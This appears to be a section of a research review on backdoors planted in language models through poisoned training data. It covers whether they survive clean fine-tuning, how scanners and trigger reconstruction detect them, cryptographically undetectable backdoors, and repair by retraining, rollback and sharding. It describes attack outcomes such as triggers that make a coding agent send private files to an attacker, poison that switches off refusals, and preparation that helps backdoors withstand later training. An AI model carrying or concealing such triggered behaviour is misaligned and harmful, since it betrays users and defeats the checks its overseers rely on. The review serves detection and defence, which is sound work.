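The brand-preference experiment by Graf and colleagues had a more encouraging result. They measured the planted preference before and after clean fine-tuning by checking which of two opposing answers the model assigned the higher probability. Before fine-tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with 0.1% poison favoured the attacker's company 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning, the difference was 2.6 points.

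Fine-tuning removed more of the preference from larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, falling from +18.6 to +7.4 points, while the largest kept 14%. In the largest model, the poison rate also no longer made much difference after fine-tuning. Rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% left shifts of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points.

Differences this small could be noise, because Graf and colleagues tested each pair of companies on 20 held-out comparisons and report no ranges from repeated training runs. The overall decline is clearer, because it appears at all three doses and with all three styles of planted text they tried. They stopped training after supervised fine-tuning, so the preference might have faded further in the later stages.

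### Why the two experiments disagree about size

Taken at face value, Hu's results suggest that larger models are at greater risk from poisoned pretraining data, while Graf's suggest they are at lower risk. The experiments differ in almost every way that could affect the outcome.

| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | A command, after a trigger | A preference for a company, with no trigger |
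| Parameters | 0.6 to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Pretraining text | 100 billion tokens at every size | 2.6 to 52 billion tokens, rising with size |
| Planted tokens at 0.1% | About 100 million at every size | 2.6 to 52 million, rising with size |
| Clean post-training | Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
| Measure | Command appears at least once in 32 tries | Which of two answers is more probable |
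| Effect after post-training, smallest to largest | 13.1% to 92.7% | +7.4 to +2.6 points |

The difference in measures probably doesn't explain the difference in results. Hu's trend also appears on single tries, and Graf's comparison of probabilities can detect a leftover preference too weak to change the model's answers, so it should find more surviving poison.

The amount of poison doesn't explain the disagreement either. Graf's largest model trained on 20 times as many planted tokens as the smallest but kept less of the preference.

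Length of training is a better candidate. Hu and colleagues used the same corpus for every size, so the smallest model trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on 25, and size and relative length of training changed together. This may matter because *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* shows that a single 774-million-parameter model's sensitivity to poison changes during training, although its experiments concern general loss of quality, not backdoors.

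In Hu's tests with 50,000 poisoned documents, larger models were trained on proportionally larger corpora, and success didn't rise steadily with model size. These were single runs, so they aren't good evidence against a rise, but the size trend is less certain than it appears from the main results.

The wording of the poison had a large effect in Hu's experiment. Documents that described the planted behaviour in ordinary prose led to the 92.7% rate, while sample conversations that acted it out led to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns something closer to a fact from the prose, which clean post-training doesn't correct. Graf's planted text, by contrast, was all questions with sample answers. Removing the chat labels didn't help the preference survive, and the largest model ended at −0.3 points. Wording could therefore explain why so little of Graf's preference was left.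 It explains the opposite trends less well, because Hu's sample conversations also worked best in the largest model, though at rates close to zero.

### What the clean data contradicts

A more promising explanation is that post-training counteracts a preference that has no trigger but not a command that depends on one. Fine-tuning examples with balanced answers counteract any planted bias, even if they never mention the two companies. Ordinary command-line examples show only what to do when the trigger is absent, and the poisoned agent already behaves correctly in that case.

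Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a small amount of opposing data can override behaviour a model has already learned. They continued the pretraining of a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens describing how a dispatcher of trading ships should follow a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. The model could still describe the charter and still claimed to prefer it, so the training had changed its choices without removing its knowledge of the charter.

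A general tendency can also survive later training, though. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on web text plus about 1% invented documents about AI systems. After identical post-training (fine-tuning and preference training), a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems chose the harmful option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 34% for a model without the extra documents. Stories about badly behaved AI systems raised the rate from 45% to 51% before post-training, but afterward that model chose the harmful option less often than the one without extra documents. The post-training data included many safety examples, which countered the bad tendency but not the good one.

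Backdoors that undo safety training also fit this pattern. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters so that a trigger made them answer harmful requests. When 2% of the refusal examples were poisoned, or about 90 records, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. Either clean preference training on harmful requests or reinforcement learning with a clean reward then brought the success rate close to zero in every model. Zhang's attack of this type also failed to survive. In both cases the later training taught the model to refuse the same sort of request the backdoor was meant to let through.

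Sanderson and colleagues describe the backdoor as deactivated, not eliminated, because poison in the fine-tuning data made a second attack on the preference data more effective. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the preference training in the combined attacks was also poisoned, so the model never went through a clean stage that could have removed the first backdoor. A direct test would be to complete the clean training first and then measure whether a few poisoned examples could bring the backdoor back more easily than they could create a new one.

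Conflict with the clean data doesn't by itself explain why model size has opposite effects. Larger models may learn more from each example at every stage. They would then learn a rare command more firmly in pretraining and keep it, because nothing in the clean data contradicts it. They would also learn more from balanced fine-tuning answers and lose a planted bias sooner. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) offers partial support. Larger models in its tests learned harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data faster on average, though the Gemma-2 family appeared to show the reverse. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

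### Backdoors in a downloaded model

A company that builds an agent on someone else's checkpoint may inherit a fully effective backdoor. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoor into three Qwen coding models with about 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger made the agent send private files to an attacker every time. They then trained the models as a developer would, with 3,000 updates on clean recordings of successful programming tasks, followed by reinforcement learning.

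| Model | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

These rates come from a single try on each of 100 prompts, so they are more serious than they look next to Hu's headline figures. An 8% rate on one try could rise to as much as 93% over 32 tries if every prompt were equally vulnerable.

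Nearly all the change came from fine-tuning. The changes during reinforcement learning amount to one prompt in 100, which is well within chance. In a second test, with the trigger near the start of the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but this could also be chance. The small effect isn't surprising, because reinforcement learning rewards or penalises only what the agent does on the training tasks. If the trigger never appears there, the agent never produces the bad command and never loses a reward for it. Hubinger's and Hu's teams also found that backdoors survived reinforcement learning.

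Across the three models, how well the backdoor lasted showed no steady relationship with model size. The largest model is a doubtful comparison because it solved 33.7% of a set of real programming problems before the backdoor was inserted and 6.7% afterwards. Whatever caused that loss could also have affected how well the backdoor lasted. A buyer who ran the same benchmark would have noticed that something was wrong.

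More clean fine-tuning reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's rate further but didn't eliminate the backdoor. An attacker who controls the whole checkpoint can also prepare it to withstand later training. In the same model, this preparation raised the rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%. A developer therefore can't assume that fine-tuning would counter a careful attacker with the 80-point drop seen without this preparation.

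Results from other fine-tuning experiments vary just as widely. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that a poisoned reasoning model with 14 billion parameters kept its planted behaviour through three further passes over clean data. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) found that training an agent with 8 billion parameters to respond to a different trigger erased about 56% of existing backdoors.

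### Mid-training and larger models

Many developers, including the Olmo 3 team, now add a stage between pretraining and post-training, often called mid-training, in which the model trains on a smaller and better selection of text. Hu and colleagues left this stage out and say its effect on poison is unknown. A clean mid-training stage might weaken a backdoor, but Souly and colleagues found that backdoors fade only slowly under continued clean pretraining, so a large effect would be surprising.

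Mid-training could also be a more effective place for poison than ordinary pretraining. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their examples of good behavior by adding them only in the last 10% of training before post-training. Some of their ways of adding bad examples also caused a lasting increase in harmful choices, whereas spreading those examples throughout training did not. If poison behaves similarly, developers should screen the mid-training mix more strictly than the main crawl, which is practical because the mix is much smaller.

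There is little evidence from large models. Zhang's 7-billion-parameter models are the largest in these studies to be poisoned during pretraining and then post-trained on clean data. Zhan's 30-billion-parameter model acquired its backdoor through fine-tuning, and Baines and colleagues studied a general motivation, not an attack. Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but they are extrapolating from a trend across three much smaller model sizes.

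### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing experiment would test a brand preference that appears only after a trigger. If backdoors persist because the fine-tuning data doesn't contradict them, this preference should survive fine-tuning much better than Graf's did, and the advantage should grow with model size. The trigger should make little difference if commands simply last longer than opinions.

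A full test would cover eight combinations. Researchers would plant a command and a preference, each with and without a trigger, and each either described in prose or demonstrated in sample conversations. To separate the effect of model size from that of training length, they would train every model size in two sets of runs, one with the same number of tokens per parameter and one with the same corpus. They would also measure each behaviour before and after every training stage, on single attempts and in a format the pretrained model can already handle.

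Such a test would take a lot of computing but is feasible. Based on Hu and colleagues' running times, pretraining one model of each of their three sizes takes about 2,900 processor-hours. Three seeds of each size would take about 8,600, and training separate models for all eight combinations would take about 69,000. The second set of runs would double that. Planting several behaviours in the same model would avoid most of this computing, but the behaviours might interfere with one another. Huang and colleagues found that a later fine-tune erased only about 36% of backdoors that shared a model with others.

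A laboratory that only wants to test its own training recipe could use a simpler method suggested by Zhang and colleagues. It would plant harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs, at several doses, and check which remain at the end. The backdoors would need to cover more than one kind of behaviour, because a recipe that removes a planted preference may leave a planted command almost untouched.

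## Testing a model for backdoors

Clean training can weaken a backdoor without removing it, so a defender needs to test a suspect model twice, first to decide whether to repair it and later to check whether the repair worked. The second test is easier if the defender has learned the trigger by then, because they can add it to many different prompts and measure the attack success rate again. In the first test, they usually know neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off, and have to search for one or the other.

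### What a clean result means

Suppose a tester adds a known trigger to $n$ prompts and never sees the planted behaviour. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate the tester can't rule out with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A run of 3,000 harmless answers puts the rate of harmful ones below about 0.1%. Whether that is low enough depends on the backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the command backdoor appeared on about 0.07% of single tries at the lowest poisoning dose that had any effect. Even a tester who already had the trigger would need about 4,300 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing that backdoor at least once. The prompts should also differ, because a trigger may work on only some of them, as one of Hu and colleagues' triggers did. Trying 30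 prompts 100 times each is therefore much weaker evidence than trying 3,000 different prompts once.

The $3/n$ limit applies only to the triggers in the test. If none of the prompts contain a backdoor's trigger, even thousands of harmless answers are almost no evidence that the backdoor is absent. Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ three-token sequences, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 32 years.

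A tester may not need the exact trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that fragments of a trigger often worked. In the smallest model tested, which had 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though another model family was less sensitive. If one token is enough, a tester has only 100,000 candidates to try. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones could also produce the harmful response.

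An attacker can make a backdoor harder to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that extra training could teach a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that a search for one string doesn't cover, because they need several triggers at once or respond to a topic or writing style.

### Reconstructing a trigger

The best-known early test is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and others published in 2019 for image classifiers. It assumes that a backdoor reduces how much an image must be changed to be misclassified. A picture of a stop sign normally needs a large change before the classifier labels it a speed limit sign, but a small sticker is enough if the classifier has a backdoor.

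*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out the procedure. For each label $t$, the tester searches for the smallest change $\delta_t$ that makes the classifier $f$ give that label to almost any clean image $x$:

$$\min \lVert \delta_t \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta_t) = t$$

This gives one candidate trigger per label. The tester then checks whether the smallest is unusually small. If $s_t$ is the size of the change for label $t$, and MAD is the median distance of these sizes from their own median, the anomaly index is

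$$A = \frac{\lvert s_{\min} - \mathrm{median}(s) \rvert}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

The usual rule flags a model if $A$ is above 2. In a normal distribution, about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. The index therefore measures how unusual one size is, and the 2022 paper incorrectly describes a flagged model as more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. If a clean classifier had ten labels with independent, normally distributed sizes, the smallest would cross the threshold about a fifth of the time.

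False alarms can also occur when the search reconstructs the normal features of a class instead of a backdoor trigger. In an example from *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse produced a "trigger" that looked like an aeroplane and made the classifier answer "aeroplane". The search can also settle on a poor candidate and miss the kind of small patch it was designed to find. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), the method becomes less effective as triggers get larger, as expected for a test that looks for small ones.

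### Why text is harder

Neural Cleanse can try every label because a classifier has a fixed list of them. A chatbot can write anything, so the tester doesn't know which output to force. Neural Cleanse can also improve a candidate trigger gradually by changing pixels in tiny amounts, which isn't possible with words. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that methods designed for classifiers with few labels work poorly with modern vocabularies, which often exceed 32,000 tokens.

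Some researchers dealt with the second problem by representing the unknown word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. The search can adjust the weights gradually and then push the mixture towards a single word. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, PICCOLO, which had an area under the curve of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models. This is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. But PICCOLO looks for a trigger that causes misclassification, so it still depends on the model having a limited set of answers.

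For chatbots, BAIT, a scanner built by a team at Purdue University, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. If a model has been trained to produce a fixed sentence, giving it the first word tends to bring out the rest, whatever the question was. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of a response and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. This needs about 100,000 starting points instead of $10^{15}$. BAIT averaged 0.98 on 125 language models, but it can find only backdoors with a fixed response, not, for example, those that make a model write insecure code.

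Bullwinkel and colleagues had less success with BAIT on models they had poisoned themselves. It detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models in three families, and on a fourth it didn't finish within 24 hours.

### The TrojAI programme

Most large-scale evidence on these tests comes from TrojAI, a program started in 2020 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Research teams submitted detectors, and government testers ran them on models the teams had never seen. Reese and colleagues consider trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach. The main alternative, looking for statistical oddities in the weights, was faster but worked best on small models and when the detector's developers had other models to compare with.

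The table gives the best trigger reconstruction score in each of the 17 rounds that Reese and colleagues list, grouped by model type.

| Type of model | Rounds | Best scores |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Text models with a narrow task | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Agents trained in simple simulated worlds | 2 | 1.00 in both |
| Cybersecurity models | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 |
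| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models came from a narrow test. Every backdoor in that round had a fixed trigger and a fixed response, and had to work more than 95% of the time. The testers later took the best detector from each of the four teams with perfect scores and ran it on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Hu's strongest pretraining backdoor worked on 50.9% of single tries, so it would count as less reliable.

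Weak backdoors aren't always harder to find. In an earlier round on question-answering models, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05 when the backdoors were weaker. The language-model comparison is also small. The two results suggest that a buyer should ask how strong the backdoors were in a scanner's trials.

Detectors also tended to specialise. In the early image rounds, several that did well on models from their own round did poorly on models from the next. False alarms persisted too, because clean models pick up accidental shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans", which are real weaknesses but not evidence of an attacker.

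A public competition in 2024 tested whether people could recognise reconstructed triggers. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in one image classifier, and contestants produced pictures of the triggers. The organisers then asked 100 people to identify each trigger from eight options. The TrojAI testers' entry came second. For the 12 backdoors whose triggers contestants knew in advance, between 3% and 92% of people recognised the entry's pictures, depending on the trigger. Guessing would give 12.5%. The entry did well on some small patches and everyday objects, but it and most of the others did much worse on textures spread over the whole image.

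### A scanner for downloaded language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed a scanner for someone who has only a model's files and doesn't know what the backdoor does. It relies on the fact that models tend to memorise their training data. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how the model picks each word. A backdoored model often writes out its poisoned training examples. In the researchers' tests, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

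The scanner then collects strings that recur in the outputs and scores each candidate $x$ on a few ordinary prompts:

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

The Greek letters are weights the researchers chose, and a low total is suspicious. The first term is low if the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the second if the candidate makes the output more predictable, and the third if the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The scanner then adds each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

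It flagged 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence (88%) and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. In one of those five, the string it found was nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

The test included too few clean models to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the earlier formula, no alarms in 13 trials is consistent with a true rate as high as 21%. If ten of 1,000 models in a public repository had backdoors, the scanner would catch about nine at its measured detection rate, but with a false-alarm rate of 5% it would also flag about 50 clean models. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models without an alarm. Each alarm does come with a candidate trigger, which a person can check.

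The detection rate was measured on 47 models, but they covered only two triggers. All 41 models in the first group had the same trigger and the same planted sentence, and the other six shared a second trigger. The researchers had planted nearly all of these backdoors by fine-tuning on data that was half poisoned, which makes it easy for a model to memorise the trigger.

Poisoned web text may leave a fainter trace because it is a tiny share of the training data and later training gives the model more recent text to reproduce. The scanner's opening markers also match the format of the poisoned fine-tuning examples, whereas Hu's most effective poison had no chat formatting. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test models poisoned during pretraining, so their 88% figure shouldn't be applied to such models.

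Even after fine-tuning, a model may not reveal a trigger that is a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 short texts from a model with such a backdoor and found one related to it, which would not have set it off. The test used one sampling setting rather than the scanner's 510, so it is stronger evidence against relying on memorised text than against the complete scanner.

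### When the harmful behaviour is known

A tester may not know the trigger but may still be looking for a particular danger, such as a model that stops refusing harmful requests. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to study this situation in *ToxScreen*. Their simplest method was to add each candidate trigger separately to about 150 prompts and rank the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

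The researchers had included the trigger in their list of about 24,000 candidates, and they inserted each candidate at the position used in training. Their result therefore shows that a tester can often recognise a trigger after trying it, but not that a search would find it. The difference is small for a one-token trigger, because a tester could try a whole vocabulary of 100,000 tokens with 15 million prompts, but there are too many longer phrases to try them all. Searches that used the model's gradients to build a trigger, without being given the planted one, never recovered it.

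They found jailbreaks instead, strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. In one model, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random candidates also made a safety classifier label harmful prompts as safe, so the ranking was uninformative. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most of these jailbreaks by measuring how strongly the weights involved in the behaviour responded to each candidate, since planted triggers suppressed that response more than most jailbreaks did. They also argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, and a cautious buyer could reject it without knowing the cause.

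Triggers based on meaning can be easier to hit by accident. One of the *ToxScreen* models had learned to respond to phrases about one American politician, but the names of two others also triggered its backdoor up to 97% of the time, so a tester who tried any of the three would have noticed. But when Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal signals to work back from a known behaviour to a meaning-based trigger, they succeeded only with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

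Internal signals are much more useful once testers know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that these signals separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly in models that had learned to switch languages. Reese and colleagues describe a similar test on TrojAI language models, where the best signal for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average. Both tests needed labelled examples containing the trigger. *LLM Forensics* also found that the features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour, so these signals are an unreliable check on a repair. They might still detect the trigger in a repaired model that no longer responds to it.

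A recovered trigger is also useful for repair. For example, the weight edit that Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) propose in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* requires one to start.

### Audits and benchmark scores

Behavioural audits look for anything odd in a model's outputs. Draganov and colleagues tried several on models that had acquired a hidden bias in favour of a politician from their fine-tuning data. In the simplest audit, they asked direct questions, such as what the model's favourite thing was, and had another model judge whether anything was unusual. This audit flagged the biased models in 100% of evaluations and a clean model in 30%.

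With so many false alarms, one alarm is weak evidence. A tester who also has a trusted model could ask both models the questions repeatedly and compare their alarm rates, which differ enough to tell the models apart. This works because the bias is always present. When the researchers made the bias appear only after a trigger, direct questioning did much worse, as did a second method, in which they wrote the start of the model's answer and let it finish. An automated auditor, which holds long conversations with the suspect model, barely distinguished either kind of poisoned model from the clean one.

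Ordinary capability tests are even less informative. Hughes and colleagues found that their backdoored models' average score on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of that of matching clean models. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores on it shifted by up to 10%, falling in models with a backdoor against refusing and rising in models with a planted negative attitude. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign, but detecting them requires a clean version of the same model, which someone who downloads a model seldom has. Harmless fine-tuning could also shift the score.

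### Backdoors that no test can find

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and others proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test. Their attacker supplies the finished model, and builds into it a check for a digital signature. If $f$ is the honest model, the backdoored one is

$$\tilde{f}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } x \text{ carries a valid signature} \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

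Only the attacker has the secret key needed to sign an input, so a tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes that forging a signature takes an infeasible amount of computing, and the security of software updates relies on the same assumption. The proof applies to any type of model, but someone who can read the weights might notice the added signature check.

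A second proof shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor even from testers who can read the weights, but only in certain simple models that start from randomly drawn features. The attacker draws the features from a rigged distribution, and testers could distinguish it from the honest one only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. The proof does not extend to the networks behind today's chatbots. Reese and colleagues list cryptographically secure backdoors among the attacks that future defences still have to address.

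These results have little bearing on poisoning through the web. Goldwasser's attacker designs the model or controls the randomness used to train it, while someone who plants comments on other people's web pages can do neither. Their backdoor has to be one a model can learn from examples through ordinary training. Backdoors planted by fine-tuning on poisoned examples have often left traces, such as memorised text and fragments of the trigger that still activate the backdoor. Nobody has proved that learned backdoors must leave such traces, so a model could still have a backdoor even if a scanner finds no traces.

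The first proof does apply to a checkpoint from a supplier the buyer doesn't trust. No set of test prompts, however large or carefully chosen, can rule out a backdoor that the supplier planted.

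## Repair when the poisoned records are known

A developer who finds a backdoor and knows which training records caused it can retrain the model without them or try to cancel their effect. How well either approach works depends on how complete the list of records is and on what the developer saved during training.

### Finding the records

The simplest way to list the poisoned records is by source. A developer who learns that a web domain changed hands or that a contractor was dishonest can look up every record from that source. This requires a log of each record's origin that survives later processing. If the developer rewrote the crawled pages, the log must connect each rewritten page to the original. If deduplication kept one copy of a page found on 50 websites, the log should still name all 50.

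An audit gives a less complete list of poisoned records. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) suggest carefully checking a random sample of the training data. If auditors check 5% of the records and recognise every poisoned one in that sample, they will find about 5% of the poisoned records.

A developer can also work back from a bad output to the training records that may have caused it. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) does this for code-completion models with a tool called CodeTracer. When a user reports an insecure completion, CodeTracer has a language model summarise what makes the code unsafe. It then retrieves the 500 fine-tuning files most similar to that code and has the language model check whether each one does the same unsafe thing.

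The researchers tested CodeTracer on 80,000 clean files mixed with 20 poisoned ones (140 for one attack). Across eight attacks and three kinds of insecure code, it missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Each of ten competing methods missed at least 17%, and usually more than half. Removing the files CodeTracer flagged cut the attack success rate to 3% or less. In one test it also flagged 40 clean files, twice the number of poisoned ones. Losing 40 of 80,000 files hardly matters for training, but a company shouldn't accuse a contributor based on such a list.

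CodeTracer looks for records that resemble the bad output. The fluent records that Draganov and colleagues used to plant a bias never showed the behaviour, so this search would have had nothing to match. Gao and colleagues also assume that the poison entered during fine-tuning and that users report bad outputs honestly. They recommend that a person review reports, because an attacker could invent a bad completion to get someone else's data removed.

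Influence functions can trace poison that doesn't resemble the output. They estimate how the model's error on a test example $z_t$ would change if a training record $z_i$ counted slightly more:

$$I(z_i, z_t) = -\nabla L(z_t)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i)$$

$L$ is the error and $H$ describes how its slope changes as the weights move. $H$ is too large to invert for a language model, so researchers approximate it. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, use one such approximation to find poison that biases a model's summaries without any trigger. The method takes less than an hour on one graphics processor for a model with 400 million parameters. They then check the most influential records for signs of poisoning, such as a negative summary of a positive article. Between 85% and 92% of the records they flagged were poisoned. The check requires some idea of what the attacker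 wanted.

Poison Forensics, an older method, groups suspect records by their gradients and tries unlearning each group. According to *UTrace* (2024), the method clears a group if unlearning those records leaves the bad output unchanged. The result is therefore only as reliable as the unlearning. *UTrace* also notes that gradients saved during training allow tracing even when the data is no longer available. In federated learning, where participants train on their own data and send in only updates, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) uses stored updates and intermediate models to identify the attacker.

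None of this is possible if the developer kept neither the data nor a record of its effect on the model. The repairs also have other requirements.

| Repair | What the developer needs besides the list | Result if the list is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The rest of the training data | Certain removal |
| Rollback | Earlier checkpoints, the remaining data and the order of training | Certain removal |
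| Retraining affected shards | A model built in shards, and a record of what went into each | Certain removal |
| Approximate unlearning | The weights, and usually some clean data | Uncertain, so the model needs testing |

### Retraining without the listed records

A model trained from scratch without the poisoned records can't have learned anything from them. Researchers therefore use full retraining as the standard for judging repairs that need less computation. But if the developer missed some poisoned records, the new model still trains on them.

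Goel and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image classifier by poisoning 500 of its 50,000 training images, then retrained it after removing between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images. Retraining brought no improvement when they removed less than 80% of the poisoned images, leaving more than 100 in the training set.

As with screening, success depends on how many poisoned documents remain. If 1,000 documents carrying the gibberish backdoor reached a web corpus, the developer would have to find more than 75% of them to get below the 250 that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and 90% to get down to the 100 that were too few. A developer that found only half would pay for a full training run and still get a model with the backdoor.

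Goel and colleagues got a different result when they swapped the labels on half the cat and dog images in the same dataset. Retraining helped steadily more as they removed more of the mislabelled images. A partial list of bad records is therefore more useful against a general distortion than against a backdoor, which a small number of remaining poisoned records can sustain.

A developer with a partial list of poisoned records could use it to search for the rest before retraining. Goel and colleagues warn that finding the rest may be impossible when the known examples are few and the poison is hard to detect. The search is most promising when the known examples share a source, because the developer can then search the log as well as the text.

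### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

If the developer has a checkpoint from before the first poisoned record, retraining can start there. None of the listed records have affected that checkpoint, so the developer repeats only the training that followed, without those records.

The saving depends on when the first poisoned record appeared. Developers usually shuffle their data, and if $k$ poisoned records are scattered at random through a training run, the first one appears on average after a fraction

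$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

of the run. With 250 records, that is 0.4%, so rolling back would save almost nothing.

In principle, the developer could roll back less far and leave some poisoned documents in the model's training. With 250 documents scattered through the run, the hundredth appears about 40% of the way through. Since 100 documents failed to plant the gibberish backdoor, a developer could try restarting from that point, without the other 150, and repeat 60% of the run. Nobody appears to have tested this. It would also be risky for a behaviour if nobody has measured how many documents it takes to plant it.

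Rollback is much more useful when the poison entered at a late stage, such as mid-training or post-training, because the developer can return to the checkpoint from just before that stage. This is a reason to keep a checkpoint at each stage boundary and to record which datasets each stage used.

Training on the least trusted data last could reduce the work needed for repair, but it could also make the attack stronger, because Tice and colleagues' results suggest that late training data can have an outsized effect.

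### Training in shards

A developer who plans for deletions can build the model so that each record affects only part of it. *Machine Unlearning* (2019), by Lucas Bourtoule and others, proposes a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer splits the data into shards and trains one model on each, without sharing information between the models. The developer also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves the model's weights before adding each slice. To answer a question, the system combines the answers of all the models.

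To remove a record, the developer restores the one model trained on it to the weights saved before that record's slice, then resumes training without the record. With 20 equal shards, this retrains at most a twentieth of the system.

The advantage disappears when there are many records to remove. If $k$ poisoned records fall at random into $S$ shards, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

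$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^k$$

With 20 shards, one record affects 5% of them, 20 records affect 64%, and 250 records affect practically all of them. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists as a limitation of SISA the computation needed to handle simultaneous requests across several shards.

Grouping the data by source would help, because if everything from one contractor goes into the same shard, the developer can remove all of it by retraining one model. Grouping does not help against an attacker who posts comments on thousands of unrelated websites.

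Even if no poison is ever found, each model in SISA also learns from less data, and the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) warns that the combined system may do worse on new inputs. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) notes that SISA combines answers by majority vote because its designers built it for classification. For a task that generated data, the researchers had to pool samples from every model instead. Pooling would not protect against a backdoor, because the poisoned model's output would be included with the rest.

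### What a vote over shards can guarantee

Where voting works, it offers some protection before anyone has found the poison. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi developed this idea in a method called Deep Partition Aggregation. A fixed rule, such as a hash of the record, assigns each record to a shard, so adding a record never moves other records between shards. Each poisoned record can then change at most one model, and so at most one vote.

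Suppose 25 models classify a street sign. Fifteen vote "stop", six vote "speed limit" and four vote for other signs. An attacker who flips one model from "stop" to "speed limit" narrows the gap by two votes. After four flips, "stop" still leads by 11 to 10. After five, "speed limit" wins by 11 to 10. The answer is therefore certain to survive any four poisoned records, whatever is in them. In general, if the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, it is safe from

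$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added records. The guarantee doesn't depend on recognising the poison or knowing the trigger, which no screen or test in the earlier sections can match. It does apply to one answer at a time, and an input on which the models nearly tie has almost no protection.

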